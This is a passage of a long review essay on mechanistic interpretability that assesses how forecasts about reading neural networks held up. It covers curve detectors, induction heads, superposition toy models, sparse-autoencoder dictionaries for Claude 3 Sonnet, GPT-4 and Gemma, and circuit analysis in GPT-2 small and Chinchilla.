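2. In the grid that links them to the later neuron, the strong positive weights themselves lie along an arch. The later neuron therefore gets a high total when early detectors respond at every point along a longer arch.
3. The early detectors for the opposite shape, a bowl, connect through negative weights at every point along the curve, so a bowl lowers the total.
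4. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

With invented weights of +1 and −1 at five points, a full arch gives a total of 5. A bowl gives −5, which becomes 0. A straight line that weakly excites both kinds of early detector also gives roughly 0. For a detector with a different orientation, the weight pattern rotates to match, so the same explanation applies to every detector in the family.

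Olah and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. Images optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually responded less while the next in the family responded more. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. That answers much of Rudin's objection to explanations that only match a model's outputs. But they left many smaller weights unexplained and couldn't rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons.

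Anybody might have guessed that an image classifier would detect curves. The team also found neurons it had not expected, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. These seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

### What the team expected of larger networks

Olah and colleagues believed that their claims would hold generally, and that with enough effort people could break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. They admitted that they had studied only a small part of one vision model. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Curve detectors and the texture detectors had appeared in several other image models, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects.

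A bolder forecast had already appeared in Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which is Hubinger's interpretation of views Olah had discussed with him. Olah compared interpretability to running a compiler backwards, turning a network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel but would be faithful to the network. He expected the work to get easier with scale for a while. On this theory, mid-sized networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and more powerful networks have crisper concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. This trend would continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien, in much the sense that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later used the word.

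This is a forecast about frontier models. It is unusually specific for its time, but it has no date and no unit for measuring crispness.

By 2021 Olah was more cautious in print. In *Interpretability*, written for a call for research proposals, he named scale as the main weakness of the approach and wrote that it might not reach large models at all. The largest circuit reverse-engineered so far had about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many. Researchers had worked out about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Olah hoped that structure in the networks would close the gap. The rotational symmetry of the curve detectors, for instance, could simplify circuits in the early layers of an image model by a factor of up to 50. A few more discoveries of that size would make a large difference, though closing a gap of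 3.5 million would take nearly four factors of 50.

### Reading a language model like decompiled code

Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Elhage, a software engineer by background, later explained the comparison on the blog Made of Bugs. He wrote that researchers can trace every step of a model's execution but lack the names and higher-level algorithms that would make the trace useful.

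A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, using units called attention heads. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contain the neurons and process each token's activations separately. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main discovery was the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Olga Petrov" and, a page later, the model reaches "Olga" again:

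1. A head in the first layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's activations. The activations at "Petrov" therefore include the fact that "Olga" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head matches the new "Olga" against that information and attends to "Petrov".
3. The head raises the probability that "Petrov" comes next.

The induction head mechanism needs two layers because its second step depends on the first. Elhage and colleagues also found induction heads in large models, so at least one result from a toy model also held in larger ones.

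They still described themselves as "a very long way" from fully reverse-engineering a large model. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team had made little progress on them. Many attention heads also interact with MLPs, so less than a third of the parameters could be understood without understanding the MLPs. The team's account of the toy models was also incomplete, because a bug in their software had hidden some of the interactions between heads in a two-layer model, as Olah explained in a later correction.

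The clearest way into the MLP layers would have been neurons that each meant one thing. The team found few of them.

### Neurons with several meanings

The problem had already appeared in image models. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting some subtle property that the two share. They concluded that it wasn't, because images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets.

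Such polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and no one can consider them separately. In Olah's example, an auditor who found a "female" neuron exciting a "nurse" neuron and inhibiting a "doctor" neuron would conclude that the model is biased. If the auditor instead found a "wheel/female/tree" neuron exciting a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, they couldn't conclude much.

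*Zoom In* offered one circuit as a clue to the cause. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal in with others to save neurons, which they called superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in an image, so later layers could usually tell which one was present. Cammarata now thinks that Olah and colleagues misread the circuit (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026).

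### Five features in two dimensions

The hypothesis needed a case where researchers knew the true features in advance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built one. They generated lists of $n$ numbers, each standing for a feature, and made a small network squeeze each list $x$ into $m$ numbers and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

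Each column of the weight matrix $W$ is the direction the network assigns to one feature. $\text{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is an adjustable offset. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the researchers designated as more important. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. With sparse features, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

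Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network computes how far $h$ extends along that feature's arrow. When feature 1 is fully on and the rest are off, $h$ is feature 1's arrow, so for arrows of length 1 each reading is the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the feature's own. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31 and that of 144 degrees is about −0.81, so the readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct reading of 1 and false signals of 0.31 on the two neighbours.

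The table shows what happens when several features are on at full strength and $b$ is zero. Features 1 to 5 are numbered in order around the pentagon.

| Features that are on | Readings for features 1 to 5 | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

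When one feature is on, the pentagon has an error of 0.19. A network that reserved its two dimensions for two of the five features would have an error of 1 whenever one of the other three came on, or 0.6 on average. The pentagon's advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the error for a single feature would be 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from leaving that feature out. Elhage and colleagues showed that a purely linear network never gains from storing extra features.

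When features 1 and 3 are on together, their arrows add up to an arrow that points at feature 2, so the network's strongest output is for a feature that is absent. When all five features are on, the arrows cancel completely.

The cost therefore depends on how often features coincide. Elhage and colleagues used a 5% chance of each feature being on for one of their pentagons. At that rate two or more are on in about 2.3% of inputs. If each feature were on half the time, the figure would be 81%. (Trained networks do a little better than the table suggests, by using a slightly negative $b$ to cut off the false 0.31 readings and longer arrows to compensate.)

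Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01. If $k$ features are active at once, their overlaps add noise of roughly $\sqrt{k/10{,}000}$ to the reading of any one feature. The noise is 0.1 with 100 active features, which is tolerable, but with 10,000 it is 1, as large as the signal.

### Why reading neurons one at a time fails

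Suppose the pentagon's two dimensions are neurons, and feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis. An activation of 0.31 on that neuron could mean that feature 2 is fully on, that feature 5 is fully on, or that feature 1 is on at about a third of its strength. That neuron alone can't show which. The second neuron's activation is different in each case, so the two neurons together can. Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle would also leave this network's outputs unchanged, so its individual neurons have no special meaning.

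Networks whose hidden neurons have their own ReLU are easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. In some conditions, many neurons each represented a single feature, while others represented several. Those that represented several often had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for the others, so a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most would think it represented just one.

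Superposition also produces misleading weights. In the pentagon, the weight between features 1 and 2 is 0.31, although nothing in the data links them. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where the toy-model paper appeared, later suggested that analysing a whole model mechanistically may depend on whether researchers can ignore these interference weights.

Superposition causes the most difficulty for claims about reliability. To claim that a model will never deceive anyone, an auditor would want a complete list of its features, to check that none is part of a deceptive circuit. A list of neurons would be enough if each neuron had one meaning, but with superposition the auditor doesn't know what the features are or how many to expect.

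### Whether size makes it worse

In 2021 Olah listed this as an open question. His 2019 theory implied that larger networks should be cleaner, since they have more capacity. The toy model gave a reason to expect the opposite, because the rarer a feature is, the less often it collides with others, and the more such features a network can pack into each neuron. Language is full of rare features. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models contain information about people as obscure as some of the paper's co-authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million.

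Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits how many features a network can pack into each dimension. If each feature is on with probability $p$, the limit is $1/(p \ln(1/p))$ features per dimension, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the limit is about 145 per dimension for features that occur once in 1,000 inputs and about 72,000 for features that occur once in a million. Since a larger model has learned more rare features, more of its features would be of the kind that can be packed tightly. The limit doesn't show how many features real networks pack into each dimension, and Elhage and colleagues hoped that the number was lower.

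Depth adds to the problem. All layers share the residual stream, which typically has a quarter as many dimensions as one MLP layer has neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and their outputs can reach later layers only through that stream.

Early evidence from language models looked bad for the 2019 forecast. By 2022 Elhage and colleagues thought that cleanly interpretable neurons were rare in large language models, while InceptionV1 had many. But this comparison isn't a fair test of the effect of size, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. A fair test would compare the same kind of model at several sizes.

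### What the founders forecast after 2022

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, work out the feature directions of an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by reducing superposition during training enough to make decoding easier. In the toy networks, a penalty on activations removed superposition but raised the loss. They thought that all three approaches "begin to look very difficult" for modern language models. They found some encouragement in the toy results, where superposition appeared and vanished abruptly rather than gradually, so large models might also have a regime without it.

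The main line of work became finding the directions afterwards with sparse autoencoders. In *Distributed Representations*, a note from early May, Olah (2023) argued that researchers must decompose a model's representations into independent parts to understand them. Later that month, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) set out what might follow if they succeeded.

Olah thought the number of features might be manageable because they come in families. Some neurons in one Anthropic language model respond to a particular word in a particular language. With 1,000 words and 50 languages, that would be 50,000 features, but a single sentence describes them all. He compared this to a large database, which people can understand through its structure without reading every entry. He also hoped that related features would have stronger connections to each other than to unrelated ones, so that researchers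 could map a network by region once they had undone the superposition. If none of this was enough, AI systems might have to do the interpreting, though he worried about relying on AI to audit AI.

The ambition was to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah gave this "a significant chance of not working" and said it was far from clear whether any of it would be possible. This forecast is much weaker than the 2019 one about Linux-sized source code. It has no date or threshold, and everything in it depends on solving superposition first, so it is too vague to judge.

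### Testing the 2020 claims on large models

Researchers have tested the claim about features most directly on frontier models, out of all the claims in *Zoom In*. The GPT-4 dictionary tests whether directions in a very large model's activations correspond to recognisable properties, and many do. The stronger part of the claim, that such features are the basic units of the whole network, remains unresolved. The dictionary's low effective compute may mean that it misses many features, or that the rest of the computation doesn't consist of features in this sense.

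Induction heads were an early success for the circuits claim in large models, but they are a small and unusually tidy case. By February 2023, when Olah summarised the work that followed the transformer framework, researchers had also described a more complex circuit of attention heads, though only on a narrow range of inputs.

Universality has been tested least at that scale. Induction heads recur in language models of all sizes, which is good evidence that one mechanism is universal, and curve detectors recur across image models. Neither finding shows that most of what researchers learn about one frontier model will hold for its successor. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive if universality proved false, but that researchers would then have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Frontier developers now replace their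 models more than once a year.

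## The 2023 forecast that extracting features from large models was an engineering problem

Olah's hopes of May 2023 all depended on undoing superposition, and five months later Anthropic thought it had a way to do so. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the activations of a tiny language model into thousands of features that people could mostly interpret. In its announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic named frontier models as the next target and wrote that, for the first time, it felt that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science."

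The forecast has no date or threshold, but evidence can still count for or against it. If the obstacle was engineering, researchers should have known roughly what to build, and more compute and better training recipes should have overcome it. If the obstacle was scientific, they should have run into problems that more resources couldn't solve, or been unable to tell whether they had succeeded.

### Doubts in 2023

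The paper was more cautious than the announcement. Bricken and colleagues estimated the size of a dictionary for one layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 entries per neuron. Each of the million entries needs 10,000 weights to recognise it and another 10,000 to rebuild the activation, for a total of 20 billion parameters. Learning rare features might also require a large share of the model's training text. They thought training the dictionary could plausibly take more compute than training the model itself.

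They also had no metric they trusted to judge whether a dictionary was good, and wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They suspected that attention heads had superposition too, but had no clear example of anyone undoing it. They were still optimistic, partly because frontier laboratories are good at large engineering problems.

Anthropic published outside researchers' comments alongside the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, had repeated the work on an open one-layer model and reproduced the main results. But more than half of the entries in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these detected the same direction in the activations. He couldn't work out what that direction meant. When he trained a new dictionary to avoid it, another such cluster formed around a different direction.

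### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic first tried the simpler approach of training a network without superposition. It forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

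So the team left the network alone and trained a second one, the sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder has two parts. For an activation $x$, the encoder gives each dictionary entry $i$ a strength:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights and $c_i$ a learned offset. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a shared offset $b$:

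$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

A dictionary feature is one such entry, a direction together with the rule that sets its strength. Researchers work out what an entry means after training, by reading the texts on which it is strong, rather than choosing its meaning in advance.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active entry in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the autoencoder from escaping the charge with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

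The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows what the penalty does. Suppose a dictionary has learned the five arrows, each of length 1, and only feature 1 is on. Entry 1 at strength 1 rebuilds the activation exactly, and so do entries 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, because their sideways parts cancel. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and about $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. The encoder can also produce this answer. If each $w_i$ is 1.45 times the entry's arrow and each $c_i$ is −0.45, entry 1 gets a strength of 1 and its neighbours get 0, where the toy network had false signals of 0.31.

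This works only when few features are on. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the toy network and reports feature 2, at strength 0.62, because that is the lowest-loss way to rebuild the activation. No other method could do better from the activation alone.

The penalty makes every strength come out too low, an effect called shrinkage. For one entry of length 1 whose true strength is 1, the total is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder gives 0.9. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest strengths for each token. Another fix, JumpReLU, gives each entry its own threshold, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

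### The one-layer model

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of its activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

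To check more than hand-picked cases, one of the researchers scored a sample of neurons and dictionary features for interpretability, from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher couldn't guess what it represented, and the median dictionary feature scored 12.

Replacing the true MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Loss recovered overstates a reconstruction's quality less here than it usually does, because zeroing one MLP layer does less damage than zeroing the residual stream. But Bricken and colleagues warned that each further percentage point would probably take more and more features.

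Entries also became more specific as the dictionary grew. In a dictionary of 512 entries, one responded to base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, there were three for base64. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. They called this division of one feature into several "feature splitting". Nobody had been looking for subtypes of base64, so the third entry is a fairly good example of what a dictionary can find and a probe can't.

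### Claude 3 Sonnet

Less than eight months after the forecast, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described three dictionaries trained on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model Anthropic was selling at the time. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

Many entries were dead, which means that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

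| Entries | Dead | Live entries | Rarest concept likely to have its own entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 token in 12 million |

The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

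Other interventions are better evidence that the entries matter to the model's reasoning. One entry fired on programming errors, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing it up made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code. Forcing it far below zero on code with a bug made Sonnet give the answer the code would have produced without the bug. Another entry fired on functions that add numbers. Forcing it on made Sonnet treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answer 3.

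The dictionary features also weren't just individual neurons found with more compute. For 82% of the features the team sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

The team then looked for concepts missing from the dictionaries. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have an entry for a concept if the concept appeared at least about once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live entries. To probably include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would therefore need about a billion live entries, some 80 times as many as the largest one had.

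Training compute is proportional to the number of entries times the amount of text. If the text has to grow in proportion to the entries, as Templeton and colleagues suggested it might, 80 times as many entries would take about 6,400 times the compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in the text needed for GPT-4, which would reduce the factor to about 1,400, though they expected that trend to break eventually. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features even in the one layer they studied. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, which they called untenable without much more efficient algorithms.

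### GPT-4 and the Gemma models

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) followed in June, announcing Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million entries. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the entries in some of their dictionaries died. To reduce this, they initialized each entry's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a training term that pushed dead entries to account for the remaining error. Only 7% of the GPT‑4 dictionary was dead. That left about 15 million live entries, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size, which is the sort of improvement the forecast had implied.

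Passing GPT-4's activations through the dictionary still reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. OpenAI also said that many entries activated with no clear pattern, and that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

Google DeepMind focused on covering more layers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of dictionaries for every layer of two small open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest also with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in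 total.

Most of these dictionaries have 16,000 or 256,000 entries, and the widest have about a million, at four depths in each model. Going by the rule from Sonnet, they should miss far more rare concepts than Anthropic's largest did. A feature may be spread over several layers, so McDougall and colleagues also built dictionaries that read many layers together. The parameter count of such a dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained versions spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Gemma 3 isn't a frontier model, so the release shows that the engineering can be done at moderate scale. It also gives outsiders dictionaries to test.

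### The part that no dictionary explains

More entries reduce the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for GPT-4 that predicts the error from the number of entries $n$ and the number $k$ that may be active at once:

$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The error is measured relative to the error of guessing the mean, so it equals the fraction of variance the dictionary misses. Only the first term depends on $n$, the total number of entries. With 128 active entries and 16 million in total, the first term is about 0.05 and the second about 0.18. If the curve is right, the dictionary misses about 23% of the variance, and adding entries would never bring that below about 18%.

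That is a huge extrapolation, and the curve holds only when $k$ is small. Gao and colleagues weren't sure beforehand that a floor should exist, but including one made the fit substantially better. They suggested that the activations might contain noise or some other kind of structure.

Noise would be harmless, since nobody needs to interpret it, but another kind of structure would mean that the method doesn't suit part of what the model represents, and a larger budget wouldn't help. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is a single direction that is active to some degree. Orientation, which the curve detectors of InceptionV1 track, fits this assumption poorly because it varies continuously around a circle. A dictionary has to divide the circle into pieces, and a larger dictionary only makes the pieces smaller. Bricken and colleagues wondered whether shapes like this explain why features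 keep splitting, and Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that such shapes exist.

A concept without its own entry, such as one of the missing boroughs, may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. This would preserve some of the information, but someone searching the entries for New York City would still not find it.

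A dictionary trained on a single layer can't capture some of the remainder. Templeton and colleagues believe that large models often spread a feature over several layers, since it makes little difference in training whether a feature sits in the 17th layer or the 18th. The residual stream at one layer includes the contributions of earlier layers but not those of later ones. They called this problem very fundamental and didn't know how to solve it.

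### Different runs, different dictionaries

A list of a model's features should come out roughly the same each time someone makes it. Bricken and colleagues tested whether this held even across two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. They trained a dictionary on each model and matched every entry in one with its closest counterpart in the other. The Arabic entries had a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation over all entries was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

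They took this as evidence that the entries reflect something real, and it is, since a pure artefact of training would be unlikely to recur in a different model. But a correlation of 0.72 means that one entry accounts for only about half the variance in its counterpart, and half of all entries have a lower correlation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) made the problem look worse.

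Splitting is probably one reason two runs can learn different entries. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one San Francisco entry, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. There are many ways to divide a topic into eleven entries, and some score about equally well on the training objective, so two runs may divide it differently.

Bricken and colleagues offered a partial reply. If dictionaries of different sizes show the same features at different resolutions, then the exact number of entries matters less, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one. That seems fair for someone exploring a model, but it is much less reassuring to an auditor, because an entry for some form of deception might appear in one run and be split among several vaguer entries in the next. McDougall and colleagues released copies of some of their dictionaries trained from different random seeds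 so that others could study the question.

### Dictionaries for random networks

The broadest objection is to how researchers check their dictionaries. Nobody can read 16 million entries, so language models do most of the checking. One model reads texts on which an entry fires and writes a short description of the entry. A model then uses only that description to predict where the entry will fire in new text, and the entry scores well if the predictions are accurate.

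*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores don't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. The sentiment probe that worked on a randomised BERT had the same problem.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023, with a different result. They shuffled the weights inside each matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many entries responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The team concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

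Both findings could be right. An entry that fires on every instance of "span" is easy to describe, so it would get an excellent automated score while revealing nothing about what the network learned. A person reading the entries can notice that they are trivial, but a score for predictability doesn't measure that. The scores can also reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention an entry that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" scored highly. They expected this kind of error to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose entries are more specific.

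The best reply is that changing an entry changes the model's output in the expected way. An autoencoder is trained only on activations from one layer, with no information about how later parts of the network use them. So when removing the Arabic entry damages predictions of Arabic, or forcing the addition entry changes a sum, that is evidence about the model and not just about its text. Random weights couldn't easily produce this match between what activates an entry and what the entry causes. Some interventions are weaker evidence because they are so extreme. Holding an entry at ten times its normal maximum takes the model far outside ordinary use, so the fact that Sonnet then talks about bridges doesn't establish how much it relies on the entry at ordinary strengths. Removing an entry is a cleaner test, but researchers have done it for far fewer entries than they have scored automatically.

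### What became of the forecast

The forecast was correct if it meant that engineering would get the method running on frontier models. Anthropic had the largest Sonnet dictionary within eight months, and OpenAI had one for GPT-4 about two weeks later. Better training methods mostly fixed the main practical problem, dead dictionary entries. The sceptics who doubted that dictionaries would work beyond toy models were wrong.

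The forecast failed on coverage. The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries each covered a single layer incompletely, and both teams thought that a full map might need many times more features. More money could close some of that gap, but it doesn't look likely to fix the error floor, the spread of features across layers, or the lack of a trusted measure of success, which Templeton and colleagues still reported after scaling up. They described some of their limitations as superficial and others as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address", which comes close to retracting the claim that the obstacle was no longer scientific.

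Dictionaries were also not fully reliable. Sonnet could name London boroughs that had no entry in its dictionary, so a missing entry for a dangerous concept would be weak evidence that the model hasn't learned that concept.

When the scaling papers came out, it was still unclear whether the extracted features were useful. Templeton and colleagues compared a few features from their dictionary with directions found by subtracting activations, and the features were easier to interpret and usually better at steering. They noted that a dictionary has to be trained only once, after which finding a direction takes just a prompt or two. But they had given the subtraction method very few examples, and said it remained to be seen whether the advantage would matter in practice. Sparse autoencoders added little on the later *AuditBench* tests.

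The evidence has refuted the forecast as most people would read it, which is that the scientific problem of reading large models was largely solved and the rest was scale. Anthropic did call engineering the "next" obstacle, and in that narrow sense the forecast was right for about eight months.

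## Tracing circuits in Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary lists some of what a model can represent, while a circuit is meant to show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Olah had warned in 2021 that circuit analysis might not scale to large models. Google DeepMind tried it in 2023 on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic tried a very different version in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models.

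### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set the benchmark for small models in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. They tested it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks the correct next name, here "Mary", above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

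They measured performance with logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the average difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

The circuit has 26 heads and works roughly like this:

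1. At the second "John", several heads attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it. They write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up that signal and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Those later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To check this account, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The 26 heads alone kept 87% of the logit gap. The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then mentioning Mary twice should confuse it, and with such sentences it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. (They admitted that someone could have thought of those sentences without knowing the circuit.)

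Other tests went worse. Disabling all the name movers should have broken the circuit, but the gap shrank by only 5%, because heads that normally play little part took over the copying. Wang and colleagues also searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the whole model disagree most. The largest difference they found was 3.09, nearly the whole original gap, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use. They also didn't explain the MLP layers, which the model needs to do the task.

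They took the work as evidence that people could understand large models mechanistically. But their first results on GPT-2 medium, the next size up, were less tidy, since some of the heads that most affected its output didn't attend to the names. It's also unclear how literally to take the list of heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) question the common habit of treating circuits with different parts as different mechanisms.

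### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran the first serious test of scale in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school biology to accounting. They wanted to know how the model gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it.

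The task is a good choice because smaller models can't do it. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, though it got 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 68% of the time.

Their first tool was logit attribution. Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the final logits are a linear function of the total, apart from one rescaling factor. So researchers can take the output $f$ of one component and calculate what it adds directly to the logits:

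$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U f$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and RMS is the rescaling factor. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D, because a head that raises all four logits equally doesn't help distinguish the letters. If a head adds 2.0 to B and 0.4 to each of the others, the average is 0.8 and its net contribution to B is 1.2. Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLP layers in total, and 45 of them (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive contribution to the right letter.

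Logit attribution misses components that work by influencing later ones. For those they used activation patching:

1. Run the model on a question whose answer is, say, A, and on another whose answer is C, and save the activations.
2. Run the first question again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the second question.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards C.

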